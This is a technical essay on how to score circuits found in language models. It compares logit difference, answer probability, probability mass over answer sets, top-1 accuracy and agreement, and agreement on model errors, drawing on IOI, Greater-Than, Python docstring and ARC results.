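Suppose the helpful components in a model add 6 to the logit difference and the harmful ones subtract 3, so that the model scores 3. A circuit with only the helpful components scores 6, or 200% of the model's score. A circuit with half of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful one scores 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem for judging circuits. The ACDC paper proposed KL divergence partly because it penalises deviations in both directions.

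This is a weakness of the total, but the logit difference is good at finding harmful components one at a time. Zhang and Nanda used it to detect both Negative Name Movers in an experiment where probability missed one.

Gao and Gao's circuit shows how large the effect can get. Besides the heads that look up labels, it includes about two dozen "brakes", which push down whichever label the model saw most recently. Ablating 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while ablating random heads raised it by 0.22. The brakes counteract a bias towards recent examples in the heads that look up labels. Without the brakes, the model leans towards whichever label came last, so its answers depend more on the order of the examples even though the average margin is higher.

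To test the circuit, Gao and Gao kept the named heads and the late MLPs and replaced the output of every other head with its output on another prompt. They replaced outputs only at the final position, which left the model's computation at earlier positions intact. The test therefore covers how the model reads out the answer but not how it stores the examples. The table gives the margins, in nats, for the two kinds of arbitrary label.

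| Heads kept in Qwen3-4B-Base | "foo" and "bar" | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao summarise the 79-head result as keeping about 60% of the margin. The table's figures give 59% for rare words and 49% for "foo" and "bar", with a confidence interval of about 9% to 84% for "foo" and "bar". Keeping a random set of about the same size did no better than keeping no heads, so the named heads clearly matter, but the percentage is imprecise.

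The additional 110 heads came from a later experiment on labels with meanings. With all 189 heads, the circuit scores about 260% of the intact model's margin on "foo" and "bar" and 210% on rare words. Gao and Gao traced the surplus by removing the heads outside the circuit, one group of layers at a time. Removing those in the later layers raised the margin, so on balance the heads there also lower it. They conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. That is fair if "complete" means that no important helpful head is missing from those layers. But the circuit is clearly incomplete as a description of what Qwen does with these prompts, because its margin is more than twice the model's.

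A score above 100% therefore usually means that something outside the circuit lowers the logit difference. It can also occur because the replacement values favour the right answer, which would explain why the Edge Pruning circuits no longer score above 100% under resample ablation. Normalisation can also raise the score, because ablating many heads may shrink the residual stream. If ρ falls by 10% while the kept components write the same output as before, the logit difference rises by 11%.

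Researchers disagree about whether to reward or penalise a surplus. Mueller and colleagues' performance ratio rewards it, while their circuit-model distance penalises it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that the distance score can be worse for a method that correctly finds harmful components. A method that ranks components by the absolute size of their effect will include strongly harmful ones in its small circuits, which lowers the logit difference and worsens the score. The objection is sound, but it applies to adding up scores over many circuit sizes. For a single finished circuit, distance from the model is still the right measure if the claim is about everything the model does on the task.

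The distance score doesn't reliably penalize a surplus either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two rankings of heads on a subject-verb agreement task. One recovers the behaviour with small circuits, while the other recovers it only with larger circuits and then overshoots. The second ranking does better on both of Mueller and colleagues' scores, because those scores give small circuits very little weight.

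*The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models check arithmetic, rejects circuits that recover too much or too little of the logit difference. Its search starts with the 100 connections with the largest estimated effects, helpful or harmful, and adds 20 at a time until the circuit recovers between 99% and 101%. Ranking by absolute size lets the search select harmful connections on the same basis as helpful ones. But the window can't rule out cancellation, since a circuit that leaves out half the helpful contribution and all of the harmful one can still score 100%. To detect that, a researcher has to ablate the components left out of the circuit, as Gao and Gao did, and see whether the score goes up.

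## Probability of the answer and probability mass over a set of answers

The probability of the right answer is how often a model or circuit would produce it if we sampled the next token many times. The logit difference doesn't measure this, as we saw with circuit A. The main weakness of probability as a metric comes from the exponential in the softmax.

### What a logit is worth in percentage points

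If a token has probability p and we add d to its logit, leaving the other logits alone, its odds p/(1 − p) grow by a factor of exp(d). The new probability is

p′ = p·exp(d) / (1 − p + p·exp(d))

Suppose "Mary" starts at 1% and five attention heads each add 2 to its logit.

| Heads active | Probability of "Mary" | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | | |
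| 1 | 6.9% | 5.9 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 35.5% | 28.6 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 44.8 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 96.8% | 16.5 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 2.8 | 0.03 |

The heads contribute equally, but the third adds 45 percentage points and the fifth adds 3. Which head counts as the third depends only on the order in which we add them. A patching experiment that restores one head at a time would measure an effect of 5.9 points for each, because each starts from 1%. An ablation experiment that removes one head at a time from the full set would measure 2.8 points for each. Every head therefore looks minor in both experiments, although together they add nearly 99 points. Measured in logits, each head contributes 2 of the total 10 in either experiment.

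For very small changes in a token's logit, its probability p changes by p(1 − p) per unit of logit. This rate is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%.

Taking the logarithm of the probability prevents saturation only at low probabilities. When "Mary" is improbable, its log-probability rises by almost 1 for each 1-point increase in its logit, but once its probability is above 80%, the log-probability hardly changes. Heimersheim and Nanda consider log-probability a good metric overall but list this saturation among its main flaws.

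Saturation also affects tests of whole circuits. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracts circuits of up to 50 neurons for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. It scores each circuit by dividing the probability the circuit gives the target word by the probability the full model gives it. Circuits with 20 neurons score 1.01 on average. The model gives the target a probability of at least 80% on every prompt, so no circuit can score above 1.25. When the model gives it 99%, the highest possible score is 1.01.

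The study also reports that circuits need a median of 12 neurons to reach 0.95. This threshold is stricter on some prompts than on others. If the model gives the target a probability of 80%, a circuit falls below 0.95 once the target's logit drops by 0.23 relative to the other tokens' logits, whereas at 99% it takes a drop of 1.8.

### Which token holds the fact

The nonlinearity can change where in a model a researcher locates a computation. Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that language models recall facts in their middle MLP layers, at the last token of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda tested how far this finding depends on the metric, using GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts. They corrupted the subject either by replacing it with another, such as the Colosseum (token replacement), or by adding random numbers to the vectors that represent it (Gaussian noise).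 They then restored the clean MLP outputs at each token position, five adjacent layers at a time, and measured how far this restored the correct answer.

The table gives the total effect at the last subject token divided by the effect at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

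When measured by probability, the last subject token has by far the largest effect under token replacement and clearly leads under noise. When measured by logit difference, it is barely ahead under token replacement, and the middle tokens have the larger effect under noise. Meng and colleagues used noise and probability, the combination in which the ratio is 1.74. They would have had much less reason to single out the last token if they had used noise and logit difference.

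The softmax probably explains part of the gap. If the corrupted prompt leaves "Paris" at 0.1%, a patch that adds 4 to its logit raises the probability by about 5 percentage points, and one that adds 1 raises it by 0.17. A position with 4 times the effect in logits therefore has 30 times the effect in probability. The metrics also measure different things. A patch that only lowers the logit of "Rome" improves the logit difference but barely changes the probability of "Paris" when that probability is low. Under noise, the choice of "Rome" is also somewhat arbitrary, since a noised prompt has no answer of its own. I wouldn't treat either column as the true ratio. It is safer to conclude that the last token matters, but that the size of its lead over the others depends on the metric.

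### A harmful head that probability misses

Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer, because it can't fall below zero. In their IOI experiment on GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda corrupted each prompt by changing the repeated name, for example from "John gave a drink to" to "Mary gave a drink to". The probability of "Mary" fell from 48% to 3%. They then restored one head at a time to its clean output and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

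Restoring a harmful head should make "Mary" even less probable. But the probability of "Mary" is already 0.03, so restoring a head can change it by no less than −0.03. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so the cutoff, two standard deviations below the mean, is 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. A harmful head is therefore detected only if restoring it lowers the probability from 0.03 to below 0.003, a drop of more than 90%.

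Head 11.10, one of the two Negative Name Movers, scored −0.022. It cut the probability of "Mary" by nearly three quarters, to about 0.008, but still fell short. This is a loss of about 1.3 logits, and the same loss would have lowered the clean prompt's 48% by 29 percentage points.

Helpful heads make this worse. Their scores can be as high as 97 percentage points, and large positive scores widen the standard deviation, which lowers the cutoff. With the same mean, a standard deviation above 0.0165 would have put the cutoff below −0.03, where no harmful head could reach it.

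The results under other corruptions mostly fit this explanation, though a higher starting probability doesn't guarantee detection. Noise on the repeated name left the probability of "Mary" at 13%, and the probability metric detected both Negative Name Movers. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones left it at 0.05%, and the probability metric detected neither head, while the logit difference still detected both. But when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names and left the repeated one unchanged, the probability metric missed both heads even under noise.

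These experiments all restore clean signals to a corrupted prompt. If one head at a time were corrupted on a clean prompt instead, the probability would start at 48% and have plenty of room to rise or fall.

Probability can also miss weaker helpful components. On the Python documentation task with token replacement, logit difference detected seven combinations of head and position, while probability detected only two of them.

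Dividing by the starting probability doesn't solve the problem. Stolfo and colleagues devised a metric for arithmetic tasks that averages two relative changes. One is the rise in the right answer's probability divided by its probability in the corrupted run. On this term, a rise from 0.1% to 1% scores 9, while a rise from 30% to 60% scores 1. Zhang and Nanda found that the term usually dominates the metric and produces extremely sharp peaks under token replacement, because the corrupted probability is so small.

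### When many answers are right

"The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" has 67 correct two-digit continuations, from 33 to 99. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, made completing such sentences a task known as Greater-Than. They scored GPT-2 small by the probability it puts on years after the start year, minus the probability it puts on the rest:

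probability difference = Σ p(y) over y > s, minus Σ p(y) over y ≤ s

Here, s is the last two digits of the start year. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means equal probability mass on each side.

A single correct token would be the wrong target. If we measured only the probability of "45", a circuit that moved probability from "45" to "46" would score lower, though that change has nothing to do with comparing years. A circuit that always predicted "45" would score very well on every prompt with an earlier start year.

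Top-1 accuracy has the opposite weakness because good and mediocre circuits both score close to 100%. GPT-2 small's most probable year was valid on every prompt, and so were 98.6% of its top five years. A circuit can lose much of this preference for valid years and still rank a valid year first. When Geng and colleagues counted any later year as correct, the published circuit scored 99.7%, and circuits from four automated methods averaged between 95.8% and 99.8%.

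Hanna and colleagues tested a circuit made up of seven attention heads, which pass on the start year, and the last four MLPs, which make later years more probable. They fed signals from prompts whose start year ended in "01" to the rest of the network. Over 10,000 prompts, the model's probability difference was 81.7% and the circuit's was 72.7%. They report this as 89.5% of the model's score, although the rounded figures give 89.0%. When they instead fed the "01" signals to the circuit, the score fell to −36.6%, so the model put more probability on wrong years than on correct ones.

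The subtraction doesn't show where the lost probability went. Since all the probabilities sum to at most 1, a difference of 81.7% means the model's mass on valid years is between 81.7% and 90.9%. For the circuit, the range is 72.7% to 86.4%. The ranges overlap, so the circuit may have moved probability to earlier years, or to tokens that aren't years. Reporting the masses on valid and invalid years separately would show which happened.

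### How the mass is spread

Moving probability between answers in the set doesn't change the set's total mass. The table shows three invented outputs for a war that began in 1741. Each puts 90% of the probability on years after 41 and spreads the other 10% evenly over 02 to 41.

| How the 90% is spread | Probability difference | p(42) − p(40) |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 42 to 61 | 80% | 4.3% |
| Evenly over 42 to 99 | 80% | 1.3% |
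| All on 99 | 80% | −0.3% |

GPT-2 small is most like the first row. Its probabilities jump just after the start year and fall 15 to 20 years later, probably because the model has learned how long wars and pilgrimages tend to last. A circuit that lost this knowledge entirely, or one that ignored the start year and always answered "99", could still have a perfect probability difference.

Hanna and colleagues checked for the second possibility by measuring cutoff sharpness, which is the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. Always answering "99" scores zero for nearly every start year. The model scored 6.0% and the circuit 8%, so the circuit's sharpness was a third higher than the model's, even though the circuit recovered nine tenths of the probability difference. They also tested a fuller specification of the circuit, which traces the start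 year back to the input and leaves less of the network running normally. Its probability difference was 71.5%, almost the same as the first circuit's, but its sharpness was higher, at 10.5%. The two circuits are nearly equivalent by probability mass, but the shape of the second one's predictions is further from the model's.

### Mass or average logits

Comparing sets of answers by their logits instead of their probability mass may give a different result. Zhang and Nanda restored individual heads on 300 Greater-Than prompts under token replacement. Using the probability mass on later years, they identified three heads, all in the published circuit. With logits, they identified the same three, a fourth from the circuit, and one outside it.

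Their logit version sums the logits of the later years and subtracts those of the earlier ones. Unlike a two-token difference, this score can change when a component raises all the logits equally, because the two sets can differ in size. For a start year of 32, there are about 35 more later years than earlier ones, so a component that raises the logit of every two-digit number by 1 adds about 35 to the score without favouring later years. Averaging the logits within each set removes this effect.

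*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares such averages for sets of words for living and non-living things. It uses the average logit of the first set minus that of the second, rather than the equivalent difference in average probability, partly because the probabilities were numerically compressed. We would expect this with large sets, since 100 words that share 20% of the probability have an average of 0.2%.

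But an average logit doesn't measure probability mass. If the two tokens in one set have logits of 5 and −5, and both tokens in another have logits of 0, the averages are equal, but the first set is 74 times as probable because of the token with logit 5. The study also tested averaging only the highest-scoring words in each set, in case irrelevant words diluted the signal, but kept the full average. Another option is the logarithm of the ratio between the two masses. It avoids the compression and gives probable words more weight, and with one token in each set it equals the ordinary logit difference. With more tokens, it no longer splits exactly into a contribution from each component.

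Whether the difference in mass or average logits works better seems to depend on the task. Geng and colleagues compared equal-sized circuits that they made by editing published ones. On the Greater-Than task, the difference in mass scored the behaviourally worse circuit higher in 2.7% of pairs, against 9.2% for average logits. On the Python documentation task, which has one right answer, it did so in 53% of pairs, against 6% for average logits. This may be because damage can raise a difference in mass. A circuit with 10% on the right argument name and 30% on the wrong ones scores −20%, while a circuit too damaged to produce any of the names scores 0.

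### Synonyms, spellings and languages

Arithmetic determines the correct answers in Greater-Than, but when the answers are words, someone has to list them. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, took their lists from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, so "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" all count as French for "shop". For each concept in each language, they added up the probabilities of the first tokens of all the listed words, and they ensured that no token belonged to two of the sets they were comparing.

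In one experiment, researchers had Llama 2 7B translate "lemon" from French to Chinese while they patched in activations from a prompt translating "book" from German to Italian, one layer at a time. They tracked the total probability of the accepted words for each combination of concept and language. When they patched early layers, the Chinese for "lemon" kept the most mass. From about layer 12 the mass moved to the Italian for "lemon", and from about layer 16 to the Italian for "book". They concluded that the model determines the output language before the concept. If they had accepted only one word for each combination, a switch between synonyms would have looked like the loss of a concept.

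Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, used a similar method on 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM, a multilingual model, but rejected this way of scoring. They instead required the whole output to match one reference word, partly because a first token can belong to the wrong word, as when "organ" and "organizer" share a first token. They also left out synonyms to keep the analysis precise and to cover more concepts, as well as lower-resource languages.

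Exact matching also produces errors. The unpatched model translated the French "femme" as "woman", but the data set's reference answer was "wife". If a patch changed the output to "wife", accuracy would rise even though both translations are acceptable. Körner and colleagues read through the outputs and found that some apparent improvements were changes of this kind, in which the patch had selected another sense of the word. In others, the model had stopped copying a French word that also exists in English, such as "coin", and translated it. Counting both "woman" and "wife" as correct would have avoided the false improvement, but it would also have hidden the change of sense.

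Even one word can have several forms. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) accepts a top answer that differs from the expected one by a leading space or capitalisation, or that the model splits into several tokens. This is more lenient than exact matching, but it doesn't add up the probabilities of the different forms. If two forms of "Paris" have 20% each and "Rome" has 25%, the top token is "Rome", although "Paris" has 40% in total.

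The probability of an answer longer than one token is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If "or" has a probability of 60% and "gan" follows it half the time, "organ" has a probability of 30%. The probability mass on a set of such answers is the sum of their probabilities.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) distinguishes two ways of scoring a patch on long answers. Next-token patching scores each token as if the model had already produced the correct tokens before it. Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of whole sequences with and without the patch. The difference matters when a patch damages the start of an answer, because next-token patching still scores the later tokens after a correct start. A circuit that can finish "organ" but would never begin it could therefore score well on every token except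 the first.

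## Top-1 accuracy and top-1 agreement

Top-1 accuracy measures how often a circuit's top token is the right answer, and top-1 agreement measures how often it matches the model's top token. Heimersheim and Nanda think such yes-or-no metrics can be suitable for confirming a finished circuit, because in some sense we care about whether the model gets the question right. They advise against using these metrics to find out which components matter.

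### The threshold

A circuit gets a prompt right when its margin, the correct token's logit minus the highest competing logit, is above zero. If an ablation lowers every margin by d, accuracy falls by the share of prompts whose margins were between 0 and d. Lowering every margin by one logit therefore leaves accuracy unchanged if the margins are all around 4, but can sharply reduce it on a task where they average 0.5.

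Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found both outcomes on IOI prompts in models with about a billion active parameters. Xu ablated small groups of heads, chosen by what they attend to. In OLMoE 1B-7B, ablating five heads of the S-Inhibition type cut the mean logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. The typical odds favouring the right name fell from about 52 to 1 to less than 3 to 1, but top-1 accuracy barely changed, from 58.6% to 59.2%. In Pythia 1B, ablating S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads together lowered the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, and top-1 accuracy fell from 90.4% to 37.6%.

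Xu concludes that top-1 accuracy is the wrong primary metric for ablation studies of these models. That seems right if we want to know which heads contribute. But without the accuracy figure, someone who saw the logit difference might have wrongly expected OLMoE to start making mistakes.

### The candidate set

All those accuracies are over the whole vocabulary. The same models look quite different if the only candidates are the two names.

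| Model | Right name beats every token | Right name beats the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | 99.8% |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | 100.0% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | 99.6% |

OLMoE is far behind on the first test and level with the others on the second. Xu attributes the difference to function words and punctuation, which outrank both names on about 41% of prompts.

The choice of candidate set also affects what an ablation seems to do. Ablating a group of OLMoE's heads that attend to the previous token raised its accuracy over the whole vocabulary by 26 points. The model already preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, so accuracy on the two-name test could hardly rise, and nearly all of the 26-point gain must have come from other tokens dropping below the right name. Depending on the candidate set, a researcher could report either that these heads badly hurt IOI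 or that removing them doesn't improve it.

A random guess is also more likely to be right when there are fewer candidates. It is right half the time between two names, a quarter of the time on a four-option question, 7% of the time among 14 argument names and 1% of the time among the whole numbers from 0 to 99. Over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it is almost never right.

Geng and colleagues took published circuits and swapped some of their edges for randomly chosen ones, keeping the size fixed. The intact IOI circuit agreed with the model on 99.0% of test prompts. Agreement averaged 66.2% with a fifth of the edges swapped, 53.0% with half swapped, and 47.7% with three quarters swapped, which is about what coin flips would give. On a task about Python documentation, which has a longer list of candidates, the intact circuit agreed with the model on 34.0% of prompts, and the circuit with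 three quarters of its edges swapped agreed on 10.9%. A score of 34% on the Python task is therefore much further above the level of a scrambled circuit than a score of 53% on IOI.

The right chance level is not always obvious. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the verb, such as "The bridge was designed by the" and "The bridge was destroyed by the". A model passes a pair if it favours words for people after the first and words for things after the second. The paper puts chance at 25%, treating each pair as two independent 50% guesses that must both be right. Its four models pass between 45% and 50% of pairs. But a model that ignored the verb would score both sentences alike and fail every pair, which would put chance at zero.

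### A circuit for Python docstrings

Programmers often document a Python function by listing its arguments in order, one per line, in a block of text called a docstring. If the function takes "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the docstring has covered the first two, the next entry should be "files". In 2023 two researchers traced how a small language model with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs predicts this entry. Some heads carry information about "size" to the position of "files", the next name in the function's definition. Others pick up "size" from the docstring's last finished line. Two heads in the final layer match the information from these two sources and copy "files" into the output.

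The model could also succeed by counting lines or by ruling out names the docstring had already used. To block these shortcuts, the researchers added arguments to the definition. The model's accuracy fell from about 75% to 56%, and the correct name's average margin over the strongest wrong name was only 0.5 logits. The researchers then resample-ablated everything except the circuit's eight heads.

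| Heads active | Accuracy | Share of the model's accuracy | Share of the model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 17% | 30% | 0% |
| The 8-head circuit | 42% | 75% | 64% |
| Circuit plus one head | 48% | 86% | 79% |
| Circuit plus three heads | 58% | 104% | 105% |
| All 32 heads | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| All except two heads | 72% | 129% | 141% |

It is equally true that the circuit has three quarters of the model's accuracy and that it has about two thirds of the model's gain over chance. The first ratio flatters weak circuits, since a random guess would earn 30%. The second gives a guess zero, which makes more sense, but it relies on 17% being what the network would score with no working mechanism. An ablated network may well have a standing preference for some position or word, so it is safer to measure that score than to calculate it. (The researchers themselves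 wrote that the circuit recovers up to half of the model's performance, which is lower than either ratio.)

I wouldn't read much into the gap between 58% and 56%. The experiments used batches of 50 prompts, and if these figures come from such a batch, they differ by a single prompt.

Accuracy rises to 72% without two of the full model's heads, which evidently interfere with the task. Higher accuracy can therefore mean that a circuit resembles the model less. Even equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that the two give the same answers. If the model is right on 56% of prompts and the enlarged circuit on 58%, they could give the same answer on as few as 14% of prompts or as many as 98%, depending on how far their mistakes coincide. Measuring the actual agreement requires comparing their answers prompt by prompt.

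### Scoring the model's mistakes separately

Zhang and colleagues compare individual answers, and call the share that match "correct agreement" on prompts the model gets right and "error agreement" on prompts it gets wrong. If the model is wrong on a fraction e of all prompts, then

overall agreement = (1 − e) × correct agreement + e × error agreement

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, so its error rate e is about 0.9%. Top-1 agreement on those 884 prompts can therefore change overall top-1 agreement by at most 0.9 percentage points.

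The table gives their IOI results for that circuit and for three found by automated methods. ACDC removes connections if removing them barely changes the output distribution, EAP-IG ranks connections using gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep.

| Circuit | Ablation | Logit difference recovered | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Mean | 95.6% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
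| Published | Resample | 64.4% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | Mean | 116.7% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| ACDC | Resample | 88.7% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | Mean | 98.7% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| EAP-IG | Resample | 90.5% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | Mean | 148.6% | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Edge Pruning | Resample | 100.2% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Two of the three automated methods reproduce fewer of the model's errors than the published circuit does, even though all three are designed to match the model's output rather than to find the right name. EAP-IG does better, but its circuit keeps much more of the model, with 6,498 edges compared with 402 for ACDC and fewer than 270 for Edge Pruning.

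With only two candidates, a coin flip would reproduce half of the model's errors. Most of these circuits reproduce fewer because they rank the right name higher even where the model doesn't. A circuit can also raise its error agreement by becoming less reliable, so error agreement means little unless correct agreement is reported with it.

Most tests included too few model errors to detect the problem. Geng and colleagues count the model's errors in their agreement score, but they use only 100 test prompts per task. At an error rate of 0.9%, 100 IOI prompts would contain about one error on average, and none about 40% of the time. Their 99.0% for the published circuit therefore reflects almost entirely agreement on prompts the model answers correctly. To get enough errors, Zhang and colleagues ran the model on all 100,000 prompts, then scored the circuits on the 884 errors and 10,000 of the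 correct answers, with weights to correct for the uneven sampling. They left out Greater-Than because the model's top answer was always right, and two benchmark tasks because the model made only seven errors on one and five on the other.

Other studies remove the errors on purpose. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* follows standard practice and keeps only the pairs that the model passes, which discards about half of its data. The model is right on every remaining pair, so accuracy and agreement are the same. The paper acknowledges that the resulting circuits don't explain the model's failures. Even on these favourable prompts, top-1 scores can show errors that the average logit difference doesn't. When the study replaced ordinary nouns with names of people, places and products, one circuit in Llama 3.2 3B recovered 97% of the model's logit difference but was right on only 81%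 of the examples.

### Near-ties

Near-ties explain little of the published circuit's failure on errors. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired 805 of the 884 IOI errors with correct answers whose margins were within 0.1 logits of the errors' margins.

Their matched figures also allow a sharper test. On IOI, if the model is correct and the circuit disagrees, the circuit must have picked the wrong name. We can therefore compare how often the circuit picks the wrong name when the model also picks it with how often the circuit does so when the model picks the right name by an equally narrow margin.

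| Circuit | Ablation | Picks the wrong name when the model does | Picks it when the model narrowly doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Mean | 14.8% | 5.1% |
| Published | Resample | 40.0% | 28.7% |
| ACDC | Mean | 11.3% | 8.9% |
| ACDC | Resample | 24.1% | 19.1% |
| EAP-IG | Mean | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| EAP-IG | Resample | 51.8% | 26.6% |
| Edge Pruning | Mean | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Edge Pruning | Resample | 17.3% | 15.7% |

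The model itself would score 100% in the first column of figures and 0% in the second. A circuit with no information about which close calls the model gets wrong would score the same in both, as the ACDC and Edge Pruning circuits nearly do.

Resampling raised the published circuit's error agreement from 15% to 41%, mostly by weakening its general preference for the right name. In the matched figures, the circuit picked the wrong name more often on close calls of both kinds, and the gap between the two columns grew only from 9.7 to 11.3 points. The fall in the logit difference recovered also fits this explanation. EAP-IG's circuit has a gap of about 25 points under either ablation, so it partly captures where the model goes wrong.

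### Rare errors and simple biases

Perhaps the search methods miss the errors because the search data contain so few of them. In a follow-up with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues gave the errors half of the total weight during the search. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement. In both cases, error agreement rose by far more than correct agreement fell, so the changes did more than make the circuit unreliable. Both new circuits still failed to reproduce most errors, and because errors are so rare, they match fewer of the model's answers overall than the original circuit did.

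Rarity can't be the whole explanation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, Google's Gemma-2 2B answers 38% of the questions used for the search incorrectly. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges still matched 80.3% of the correct answers but only 54.4% of the errors.

Error agreement may also be too easy to improve. Every error on IOI consists of choosing the repeated name, so one could add a constant to that name's logit and reproduce some errors without learning anything about their cause. This changes the circuit's answer on every prompt where its margin is smaller than the constant. Adding a constant undermined one attempted remedy, in which Zhang and colleagues took the replacement signals from prompts that the model gets wrong. The circuits then reproduced more errors, but the constant reproduced at least as many with about the same loss of correct answers.

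On ARC-Challenge, a correction of this kind accounts for part of the gap. For a circuit with 2% of the edges of Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, fitting a separate constant for each answer letter raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3% on 169 held-out questions. Since both improved, the circuit had probably lost some of the model's general preferences among the letters. The constants restore those preferences from outside the circuit, so they don't identify the components that produce them.

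### Docstrings and multiple-choice questions

The model makes many more errors on docstrings, getting 3,536 of 10,000 prompts wrong when it chooses among 14 argument names. The table gives the results under mean ablation, with overall agreement calculated from the other two columns.

| Circuit | Logit difference recovered | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
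| Published, 8 heads | 102% | 77.1% | 35.8% | 62.5% |
| ACDC, 52 edges | 99% | 74.8% | 37.2% | 61.5% |
| ACDC, 129 edges | 73% | 67.7% | 53.3% | 62.6% |
| EAP-IG, 500 edges | 65% | 65.6% | 69.4% | 66.9% |

Ranking the four circuits by logit difference recovered gives the reverse of their order by error agreement. The published circuit scores almost perfectly on logit difference recovered but worst on error agreement. Overall agreement is nearly the same for the first three circuits, although the 129-edge circuit reproduces about half of the errors and the other two just over a third. Overall agreement hides this difference because the circuits that match more errors match fewer correct answers, not because errors are rare.

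EAP-IG's circuit is the one clear exception to the general pattern, since it reproduces errors slightly better than correct answers. After margin matching, the gap widens to 69.4% on errors against 56.7% on correct answers. It is also the largest of the automated circuits, so this is weak evidence that the search method explains the difference.

A smaller gap between the two kinds of agreement isn't necessarily an improvement. Under resample ablation, the published docstring circuit's gap shrinks from 41 points to 8, mainly because correct agreement drops from 77.1% to 47.2%, while error agreement rises by only 3 points.

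With 14 candidates, a circuit can also fail to reproduce one of the model's errors in two ways, by giving the right answer or by giving a different wrong answer. The first could mean that the circuit lacks whatever causes the error, and the second that the circuit is broken. Both count as disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues recommend that future studies count them separately.

Near-ties explain more of the gap between correct answers and errors on the multiple-choice questions than on IOI. With 2% of the edges of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct answers on ARC-Challenge and 54.9% of its errors. Among correct answers with margins as small as those of the errors, it reproduced only 46.7%, so the gap reversed. For Gemma on the easier ARC questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after matching for margin in circuits with 5% to 20% of the edges. For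 subtraction in Llama, only 20 of the 56 errors had a correct answer with a similar margin, too few to show whether near-ties explain the gap. The claim that circuits reproduce errors less well than correct answers is therefore well supported for IOI and for most of the docstring circuits, but only in some cases for the multiple-choice tasks.

### Repairing the IOI circuit

Zhang and colleagues found the enlarged IOI circuit described in the first section by searching 3,574 possible additions, each of which restores one head at one kind of position in the prompt. Enlarging the circuit raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered correct agreement by 0.41 points. Their search used gradients to select promising additions, then measured the actual effect of the best few, alone and in combination. It rewarded error agreement, penalised extra components, and heavily penalised any fall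 in correct agreement of more than half a percentage point. Afterwards they deleted every addition whose removal did little harm.

The published circuit has 26 heads, each active at one kind of position. The final circuit has 63 additions, bringing the total to 89. On 26,000 new prompts, it reproduced 137 more of the model's 225 errors than the published circuit did, but 106 fewer of its correct answers. Overall agreement therefore rose by only 0.12 percentage points, and a researcher who looked only at that metric would have seen no reason to add any heads.

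Some improvement was expected, because any addition brings a circuit closer to the full model. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%. Adding 63 random components therefore typically doubles error agreement, but the best random set still fell 34 points short of the chosen set. Adding a constant to the wrong name's logit, set to match the repaired circuit's correct agreement, reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. The repaired circuit must therefore contain information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

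The repair also works under resample ablation, which wasn't used in the search. Error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%. Since both improved, the added heads can't merely be biasing the circuit towards the wrong name.

Patching experiments connect the additions to the S-Inhibition heads, which steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. When Zhang and colleagues fed the altered signal from those heads in the repaired circuit to the Name Movers in the original one, the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 recovered errors. A second route runs through five heads in the first layer, which change how later heads find the right name. Copying only that route's effect reproduced 35 of the 137. These results suggest that the original circuit has the right heads for selecting a name but lacks some of the inputs that cause them to select the wrong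 one.

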